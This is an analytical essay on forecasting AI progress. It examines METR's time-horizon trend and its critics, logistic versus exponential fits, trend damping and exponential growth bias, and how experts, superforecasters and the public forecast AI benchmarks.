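*Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) makes more detailed objections, first that the tasks are artificial. A computer can score all of them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR rated its tasks for messiness, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Its later measurements of judgement also suggest this, as do OpenAI's internal data, in which the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026 (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

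Witkin also suspects that some models had seen the answers. Most of METR's longer tasks come from a collection called HCAST. Of the 35 HCAST task families that he could trace to METR's chart, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. If newer models have memorised more of this material, the measured growth is faster than the real growth. The size of this effect is unknown, but it is a more serious problem for forecast dates than a constant error in the measured task lengths.

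His strongest criticism is of the human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and obtained only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It also paid them by the hour, so slower work earned more, although bonuses for speed reduced that incentive. Someone earning $100 an hour who spent an extra hour on a task that took four hours on average would earn another $100, but could lose a $400 bonus for being the fastest.

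Later analyses suggest that errors in the human times affect the horizon much more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post whose code was almost all written by AI, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months.

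One kind of error could still change the growth rate. METR estimated the times for most long tasks, and Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that a systematic mistake in these estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is twice as high as it should be, while the estimates for earlier models are correct:

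| Starting model | Doubling time with 320 minutes | Doubling time with 160 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 187 days | 202 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 113 days | 193 days |

The same mistake changes the long-run doubling time by 8% and the recent one by about 70%. The replies to Witkin therefore support the long-run trend better than the recent acceleration, which forecasters who expect very early dates rely on. ErnestScribbler raises a related problem, that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but the available data could not settle whether it did.

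The slope may also change. The note for METR describes a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, in which each doubling can take less time than the last. Changing one assumption about how quickly the doublings get shorter moves the model's forecast for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and past horizons provide little evidence about that assumption. Marcus worries about people overlooking a possible slowdown, which he compares to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college.

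### When new points bend the line

On an index chart, faster progress appears as a bend in a straight line. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that pace continued, a score 20 months away at the old rate would take about 10 or 11 months to reach, or between 7 and 13 across the interval.

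METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a reader who followed only compute would have had no warning of it. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but says much of this was the company catching up with its competitors. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change.

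The bend also depends on which models appear on the chart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same pace. He thinks that reading is no longer possible once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

A few data points at the end of a chart can determine whether a reader sees a one-time jump or a lasting increase in slope, and the two readings lead to different dates. If scores rise 15 points a year, a one-time jump of five points brings every later milestone forward by four months. If the slope instead rises permanently to 1.9 times its old value, every wait shrinks by almost half, and a milestone ten years away comes more than four and a half years sooner.

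Several forecasters shortened their timelines after the investigation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the changes but asks whether people should be so sensitive to "the exact set of points" on one graph. The forecasters had also read METR's other findings, including interviews with Anthropic's staff, so their revisions don't isolate the graph's effect. Only a randomised experiment with AI charts could measure that effect, and nobody appears to have published one.

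## When is it a mistake to forecast less than the trend?

A forecast below an exponential trend may reflect exponential growth bias, or the forecaster may expect the trend to slow down. That expectation turns out wrong only if the trend continues.

### Why people expect trends to flatten

Trend damping means forecasting less change than the past trend would give if it continued. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) gave 350 MBA students graphs of series that differed in trend and random variation, and compared their forecasts with those of a simple regression. The students forecast too little change, whether a series was rising or falling. They also gave too little weight to the random variation when judging how uncertain their forecasts were. Lawrence and Makridakis nonetheless thought that damping "appears to reflect a good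 deal of common sense".

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, explain why forecasting less than the trend might be reasonable. Animal populations, tumours and new technologies often grow exponentially at first, then run short of resources and level off. People who have seen many such trends would be right to expect the next one to flatten too. Damping the trend also made longer-range statistical forecasts more accurate in Gardner and McKenzie's 1985 comparison of 1,001 real series, and a later comparison of 3,003 series confirmed it.

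Feddersen (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* that people are familiar with diminishing returns but have a poor grasp of exponential growth.

### Testing whether damping is a habit or an error

People might also damp trends because they start from the last value and adjust too little for the growth. Harvey and Reimers saw that forecasts of series already levelling off could help distinguish this explanation from the one that people expect a typical amount of flattening. People who adjust too little would forecast too low on any rising series, while people who expect typical flattening would forecast too much growth when a series flattens faster than usual.

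In their first experiment, people saw 50 points of a company's sales and clicked on a graph to predict the next eight. The points followed the curve

y = 50 + 300 · (x/50)^k

plus random noise. With k above 1 the curve accelerates, and with k below 1 it flattens. The 662 people in the analysis forecast too little growth for most of the accelerating curves, but those who saw a wide range of shapes forecast too much for the two flattening ones. More noise made both errors larger. These errors occurred even though people saw the correct values after every forecast.

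People also gave lower forecasts for the same accelerating curve when most of the other series they saw were flatter, so they may have been drifting towards the average of what they had just seen. To rule this out, Harvey and Reimers ran an experiment in which each person saw only one series. The 965 people in that analysis still forecast too little growth for straight and accelerating series, and slightly too much for flattening ones.

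The experiments show that too small an adjustment cannot be the whole explanation, but they don't show that people compound correctly. Even the steepest curve would have risen by only about a third over the eight forecast periods, whereas the index in the classic pollution experiment nearly tripled every year. A sensible expectation that growth will flatten could explain why people forecast slightly below the trend on an ordinary sales chart, while bad arithmetic causes most of the error when growth is fast.

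A stricter test would be to tell half the participants that the growth rate will stay constant. Those who damped because they expected a slowdown should then forecast the full exponential, and any remaining shortfall would be exponential growth bias. Harvey and Reimers count Keren's inflation study as evidence for their account, because experience of high inflation may explain why Israelis damped less than Canadians. But Keren had told the Canadians that the rate would stay constant, so their experience cannot justify their low answers.

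### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

A forecaster who expects a slowdown needs to know when it will come, and the data say little about this until late. Let E be the value the exponential would have reached and K the ceiling. The logistic curve that starts out with the same growth is

y = E / (1 + E/K)

The curve is below the exponential by the fraction y/K, so a quantity at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential. The table starts each curve at about 1.

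| Doublings of the exponential | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 15.7 | 60 | 204 | 506 | 804 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 39 | 72 | 91 | 98 |

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, and its gain per period then begins to fall. At that point, the curve is only one doubling below the exponential it followed early on. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a little over two doublings, so a single measurement of that precision could not show that a model had reached the inflection point.

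Estimating the ceiling is harder still. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and the quantity has reached 13.8, whereas exponential growth would have brought it to 16. A forecaster who knows the early growth rate exactly can solve the equation for the ceiling, K. If the measurement is 10% too low, the estimate is 55. If it is 10% too high, the estimate is 293, and if it is 16% too high, the equation gives no ceiling.

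These errors greatly change the forecast date. With the true ceiling, the quantity reaches 80 after 8.6 doubling times. With a ceiling of 293, it reaches 80 after 6.8, and with a ceiling of 55, it never does. On an exponential, the same 10% measurement error would move the date by about a seventh of a doubling time.

### The sigmoid of February 2026

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in METR's time horizons might already be slowing. They fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to the 50% horizons of 15 models that had each been among the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had reported that its own sigmoid fits put the inflection far in the future.

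Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling of their curve, but it was probably below 4.6 hours. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a measured horizon of 138 minutes, and the curve typically misses the measurements by about 5 minutes. The horizon at the inflection point was therefore probably below 138 minutes, and the ceiling is twice the value at that point.

One model had apparently passed that level before the preprint appeared. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model came out five days after the last one in the fit. Its confidence interval was too wide for this result alone to refute the curve, but METR put later models much higher, with Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or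 more.

Those two results come from METR's January 2026 tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by a factor of 1.55. Dividing both results by 1.55 still leaves almost 8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 10 for Claude Mythos Preview, so the curve is too low even after adjusting for the new tasks.

The sigmoid looked convincing partly because Ge and colleagues measured its errors in minutes. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. When errors are squared in minutes, a 10% error for GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much as a tenfold error for GPT-2 (20 seconds instead of 2), so the last few models largely determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which makes an error by a given factor count the same for every model.

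Another of their results shows that comparing errors reveals little about the shape of growth. Ge and colleagues also fitted a curve made of two exponentials, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that OpenAI introduced with o1. This curve can be made almost identical to METR's exponential by making the reasoning part tiny. Yet its error was 2,875, eight times METR's. The difference must come from how they fitted the curves, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

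A logistic curve also implies that the doubling time should have doubled by June 2025, because the relative growth rate at the inflection point is half what it was at the start. A logarithmic chart would show this slowdown. METR's January estimates instead gave shorter doubling times for more recent data.

### What the preprint got right, and its second forecast

Ge and colleagues were more cautious than their critics suggest. They said they weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast, called continued exponential growth plausible, and wanted to use later data to choose between the curves. They were right that past data alone can't rule out a plateau, but they went further in their conclusion and wrote that the increase "is not exponential".

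Their preferred explanation is a second model, in which basic abilities and reasoning each follow a sigmoid and overall progress is the product of the two. Basic abilities pass their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning in June 2026. Overall progress then levels off unless there is another breakthrough. This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the shape of one curve, because it includes a cause.

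This second model matched METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the simple sigmoid's failure doesn't refute it. But METR's original trend implied a horizon of only about four hours for that month. Both forecasts were too low, and the second model's assumed plateau didn't cause the error.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better method to choose between curves. It fitted several to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues also attribute the recent gains to reasoning, so the disagreement is about how much longer reasoning can produce them.

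### Predicting the end too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the preprint first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to assuming that it ends just when someone analyses it.

Forecasts of solar power rank second. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra compares the solar capacity that countries added each year with the projections in successive editions of the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Edition after edition projected that yearly additions would level off, but they kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third, because they repeatedly showed the decline slowing earlier than it did.

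These forecasters repeated the same mistake, although each new year of data gave them a chance to correct it. Trend damping can explain this. People who believe that growth must flatten soon can postpone the expected slowdown by a year each time, without questioning the belief.

Alexander chose his examples because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often expecting a slowdown is wrong. He also mentions the airspeed record, which levelled off at about 3,500 km/h and where expecting a slowdown would have been right. The thousands of series in the forecasting competitions are a less selective sample, and damping the trend improved those forecasts on average. But most were ordinary business and economic series, so that average is weak evidence about technologies that double every few months.

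For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it changes within the next t years is

t / (a + t)

He dates the AI trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it a 22% chance of changing within two years. But this estimate depends on which trend he means. The faster growth that METR measures from 2024 is only about two years old, so the same formula gives it a 50% chance of changing within two years.

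By this rule, a trend is more likely than not to continue for any period shorter than its current age. If a seven-year-old trend would reach a threshold in two years, a forecaster should therefore keep that date as the median and put about a fifth of the probability on other paths. Uncertainty about the trend justifies a wide forecast, but moving the median later requires a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

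### Slower progress in real work

Naam gives such a reason in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), arguing that benchmarks overstate both what AI can do in real research and how fast it is improving. From company data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's trend gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

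A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 22 months at one doubling every 131 days. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data can't show whether the gap is widening.

OpenAI reported that its agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's success formula to the middle of each range gives rough horizons for the two months:

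| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, the data support Naam's view. At 50%, the time horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's trend since 2023, which doubles every 4.3 months. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but success also began to depend less on task length, which held down the 80% horizon. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

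Growth in benchmark scores did not slow at OpenAI over a similar period. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should double every 3.7 months. At that pace, it would grow from 16 minutes to an eight-hour day in a year and a half, compared with more than seven years at a doubling time of 19 months.

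OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could greatly affect the overall success rate, because agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring went from 20% of them to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. Researchers might equally have begun to delegate harder work, which would hide real progress.

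Naam's evidence therefore justifies a later date for a milestone that requires reliable work inside a company, but not for one defined by METR's 50% horizon. Eight months of data from one company are also a weak basis for estimating a long-run growth rate.

### Faster progress on benchmarks

Trends can also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising nearly twice as fast as before. Extending the old trend would have given too low a forecast, and damping it would have given an even lower one.

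The size of the acceleration is much less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the investigators analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. A score that would take 20 months to reach at the old pace would take about 18 months at the lowest estimate, 14 at 1.4 times, and 7 at the highest.

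Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

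Outsiders can't check most of the rest. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

METR's findings and Naam's are compatible, because models can improve faster on well-defined tasks while reliable performance on messy work improves slowly, and because the two sets of data come from different companies. A forecaster has to identify which kind of task the milestone involves before judging whether the benchmark trend is too fast or too slow.

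The report also led some people to extrapolate the acceleration itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her calculation assumes that the growth rate will keep rising, a much stronger assumption than constant doubling, and the evidence for it covers about one year at one company. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

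## How do experts, skilled forecasters and the public differ on AI trends?

Expertise in a subject reduces exponential growth bias but doesn't remove it. In *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) asked people in four experiments to estimate that effect. Both laypeople and experts underestimated it at growth rates above 1%, but the experts underestimated it less. Incentives for accuracy made no difference.

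The blog Econlib (2009) quotes some of the results. One task asked for the total growth of an economy that grows 5% a year for 25 years, which is 238.64%. About nine in ten participants answered too low, and only 10% to 15% gave a figure between half and twice the correct one, so at least seven in ten must have answered below 119%. Even adding 5% twenty-five times, without compounding, gives 125%. An economy growing at 5% a year takes about 16 years to grow by 119%, so these participants left out at least nine years of growth.

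Most of the error in the estimates probably came from people misjudging compound growth, because the estimates improved only slightly when Christandl and Fetchenhauer described the growth as a financial investment. Econlib instead treats the result as evidence that people are too pessimistic about the economy.

AI researchers may know better than other people whether a trend in their field will last, but building AI models gives them no particular practice in extending a curve. Their past forecasts are therefore a better guide to whether their expertise helps.

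### Forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Participants, who included 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

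| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even good forecasters sometimes give a low probability to something that happens. If the four results had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But faster progress in language models made all four more likely, so the results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

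The AI experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and were less surprised by the results, but that may not mean they were better at extending trends. Optimism about their own field would explain the pattern equally well. The climate experts, a different group, were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

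The climate results are also evidence against the idea that everyone underestimates growth. People expected direct air capture, a young technology, to grow quickly, and their forecasts were far too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the difference between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

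Yet individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, but it did well overall, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The two groups' similar scores are therefore weak evidence about how well either forecasts fast growth. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

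Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress can make the opposite mistake and overestimate it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a survey of forecasts for 2025. One of the project's forecasters did worst, relative to other participants, on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and two others did worst on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. All three had predicted faster progress than occurred. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, progress was faster than the participants' combined forecast. So whether a forecast is too fast or too slow depends on both the benchmark and the forecaster.

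### What the panel saw and wrote in 2025

In its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions, which allows a closer comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* covers the panel's first three surveys, of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, experts 44 and the public 29.

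Respondents saw background information and historical data with each question, and they could either type their forecasts or drag points on a time-series chart. They also explained their forecasts in writing.

In one question, experts, superforecasters and the public forecast the best AI score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath problems, which was 19% in April 2025. The median expert forecast 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the public forecast lower scores of 27%, 38% and 50%.

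People with high and low forecasts both wrote about S-shaped curves but drew opposite conclusions. One person with a high forecast wrote that benchmark scores tend to be "roughly sigmoid-shaped over time", so gains would grow as scores approached 50%. Some people with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over and the flat part of the curve had begun. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so a score of 19% could be past the steepest point only if scores would level off below 38%. The best score had already reached 29% by August 2025.

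Because a percentage score can't grow exponentially forever, it helps to convert these forecasts into odds of success, which have a constant doubling time on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The best score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, so the odds had been doubling about every two months. The median forecasts imply the following doubling times:

| Period | Experts | Public |
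|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | 9 months | 13 months |
| 2026 and 2027 | 17 months | 33 months |
| 2028 to 2030 | 28 months | 51 months |

Both groups expected progress to slow sharply at once and then slow further. Some slowdown was reasonable to expect, since the first few problems a model solves may be unusually easy and a test may contain faulty questions. But later results on harder problems suggest that both groups expected far too much of it. By September 2026, a model had solved almost all of the harder Tier 4 problems, which the forecasting question excluded. The institute plans to judge the forecasts on the original problems, so this comparison is approximate.

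The groups ranked differently on a question about self-driving taxis, which provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Experts forecast a share of 7% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, the public 5% and 12%, and superforecasters 2% and 8%. The experts' forecasts imply that the share would double about every seven months until 2027, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply every 11 months. After 2027, the implied doubling time is about two years for experts, 18 months for superforecasters and more than two years for the public.

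Some people with high forecasts explicitly extrapolated exponential growth. One wrote that the driverless taxi company Waymo was "more-than-doubling every year". People with low forecasts pointed to snow, regulation, cost and the difficulty of expanding to new cities. These are reasons to doubt the growth rate, and they could be wrong without involving any error in arithmetic.

The differences between groups are small compared with those between individuals. For FrontierMath in 2030, the middle half of experts gave medians between 60% and 90%, and the middle half of the public between 35% and 70%. The public's lower forecasts don't seem to come mainly from careless or unskilled respondents. The institute had accuracy scores from other studies for some of these people, and they were only weakly related to the AI forecasts. More accurate people expected somewhat slower progress on self-driving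 taxis and drug discovery, but somewhat more investment in AI.

The panel's fourth survey gave another reason to suspect that forecasts were too low. Its questions about AI research included one on a difficult programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

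### The time-horizon forecasts of spring 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best value was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Respondents predicted the best value by the end of the year and when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

The table gives the median forecasts and the doubling times they imply. The survey opened 255 days before the end of the year, so the implied doubling time in days is 255 / log₂(forecast / 1.5).

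| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time | 216 days | 209 days | 255 days |
| Date of an 8-hour horizon if that doubling time continued | September 2027 | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| Date if the horizon instead kept gaining the same number of hours a year | September 2028 | July 2028 | April 2029 |
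| Year given for 80% success on 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

All the implied doubling times are much longer than the 131 days that METR estimated for the trend since 2023. Each group's short-term forecast also conflicts with its date for an eight-hour horizon. If growth continued at the exponential rate implied by the short-term forecasts, all three groups should have expected an eight-hour horizon in 2027. The superforecasters gave 2028, which is consistent with extending their short-term forecast in a straight line. The experts and the public gave dates later than even a straight line would imply.

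If each date falls in the middle of the year given, the forecasts imply that the doubling time will rise after 2026 to about 15 months (superforecasters), nearly three years (experts) or more than seven years (the public). The three groups made almost the same forecast for December, but they differed by up to nine years on when little more than one further doubling would be complete.

Uncertainty alone can't produce this conflict within one person's forecasts. The best horizon so far never falls, so someone who gives even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030 must also have a median forecast of eight hours for 2030. The growth in that person's median forecasts has to slow to match. A group's medians can still conflict, because the experts near the middle on one question may not have been near the middle on the other.

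In 2022, superforecasters expected much slower AI progress than experts did, and in the panel's first surveys they expected slightly slower progress. By spring 2026 this had reversed, with superforecasters expecting AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than experts did and AGI to arrive three years earlier, in 2047 instead of 2050. The AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave a median probability of 80%.

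Superforecasters also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts or the public did. The panel used the Technological Richter Scale, on which 7 means the technology of a decade, 8 that of a century and 9 that of a millennium. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

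*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeatedly surveying the same people may help distinguish real changes of opinion from noise. The forecasts here were noisy, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a level and 11% lowering theirs by as much. Still, changes in who answered can't easily explain the small average rise in both expert groups.

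Experts and superforecasters have sometimes agreed about what a benchmark result would mean. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median probability of 20.5%, and superforecasters 18%, that AI development would accelerate threefold if AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Neither group thought beating humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would be very informative, because many already expected models to master that benchmark by 2027.

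### Linear thinking, or an old doubling time?

The year-end forecasts look like underestimates of exponential growth, but another method gives almost the same numbers. The table applies different methods to a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The straight line also uses one earlier value, the 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Method | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
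|---|---|
| Straight line from Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's best-known estimate | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 196.5 days (fit since 2019) | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 130.8 days (fit since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| Doubling every 88.6 days (fit since 2024) | 11 hours |

An expert who answered 3.4 hours could have ignored compounding, which is a mistake about growth, or compounded correctly with the figure METR published in 2025, which is a choice of data. The median forecasts don't show which happened, but the written reasons could if people mentioned the doubling time they used.

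Other forecasters expected faster growth. In March 2026, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a play-money market on the prediction site Manifold, gave a 70% chance to a doubling time below four and a half months and 5% to one above seven months, which is roughly what the experts on the panel implied a few weeks later. The market concerned the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had found almost the same doubling time at both success rates.

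Traders had been more cautious when they bet on a level. In December 2025, the median forecast on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* was about nine hours. The market's description equated eight hours with a doubling time of about seven months, and 12 hours with 5.3 months. Traders gave only a 15% chance to a horizon of 16 hours or more, and METR later placed Claude Mythos Preview in that range.

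The difference between the two markets could mean that people forecast faster growth when a question names the doubling time. News could also explain it, since METR published shorter doubling times and the high estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in between. The two markets may also have had different traders. An experiment would have to ask both questions on the same day.

### Why were the later dates so late?

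An old doubling time can explain the forecasts for December 2026, but not the forecast dates for eight-hour tasks. Even if the time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight hours by September 2027.

Exponential growth bias is a possible explanation, since people in some experiments gave answers below a straight line. But it would have to affect the two questions very differently. The experts' forecast for December implies 61% of the growth rate in METR's trend since 2023, while their date of 2030 implies only 21%. For superforecasters the figures are 63% and 39%, and for the public 51% and 8%. The formula from 1975 can't produce both answers, because it assumes that a person always takes into account the same share of the growth.

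The panel's date forecasts also implied slower growth than its amount forecasts did. Schonger and Sele found the opposite when they told students the growth rate. This points to different beliefs about the trend's future more than to arithmetic.

Deliberate damping fits the pattern better. In the earlier forecasts about FrontierMath and self-driving taxis, growth also slowed over time, and people gave specific reasons for expecting that. But some forecasters may have first found a high number intuitively implausible and then looked for an obstacle. Forecasters can also have a sensible reason to expect a slowdown and still exaggerate its size, and seven years per doubling would be an extreme slowdown for a horizon that had recently doubled in months.

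Respondents may also have understood the second question as a harder test, because it referred to tasks of eight hours "or more". Imagining 16-hour tasks would add only one doubling, or about seven months at the slower rate, so it can't explain a delay of several years. But a forecaster who imagined ordinary software work, with unclear goals and other people involved, could reasonably have named a much later date, because models do worse on such work than on METR's tasks.

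Measurement may have added some delay too. To measure an 80% horizon of eight hours, METR also needs reliable results on longer tasks, and it had few longer tasks with measured human times. Someone could therefore expect a model to reach the threshold well before METR could confirm it.

Individual answers could help distinguish these explanations. If the harder-test explanation is right, people who wrote about messy real-world work should have given the latest dates, even if their forecasts for December were high. If damping was responsible, people who gave late dates should have named obstacles, such as a shortage of data or computing power. Bias would be more plausible for people who gave late dates but expected no obstacle and thought the current doubling time would continue. The group medians don't show how many people fit each explanation.

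The public's forecast dates are particularly hard to interpret. Members of the public may be worse at compounding, but they may also know less about AI, and they spent less time on the survey. Everyone saw the same baseline, but experts could add their own knowledge of newer models. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't measure exponential growth bias, even though laypeople showed more of it in the experiments on economic growth.

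A shared baseline can mislead every group if it is out of date. An earlier survey gave respondents a baseline of 2% for the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, but a revised study later put the figure at about 4.1%. The baseline in the spring 2026 survey became outdated before the survey closed, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

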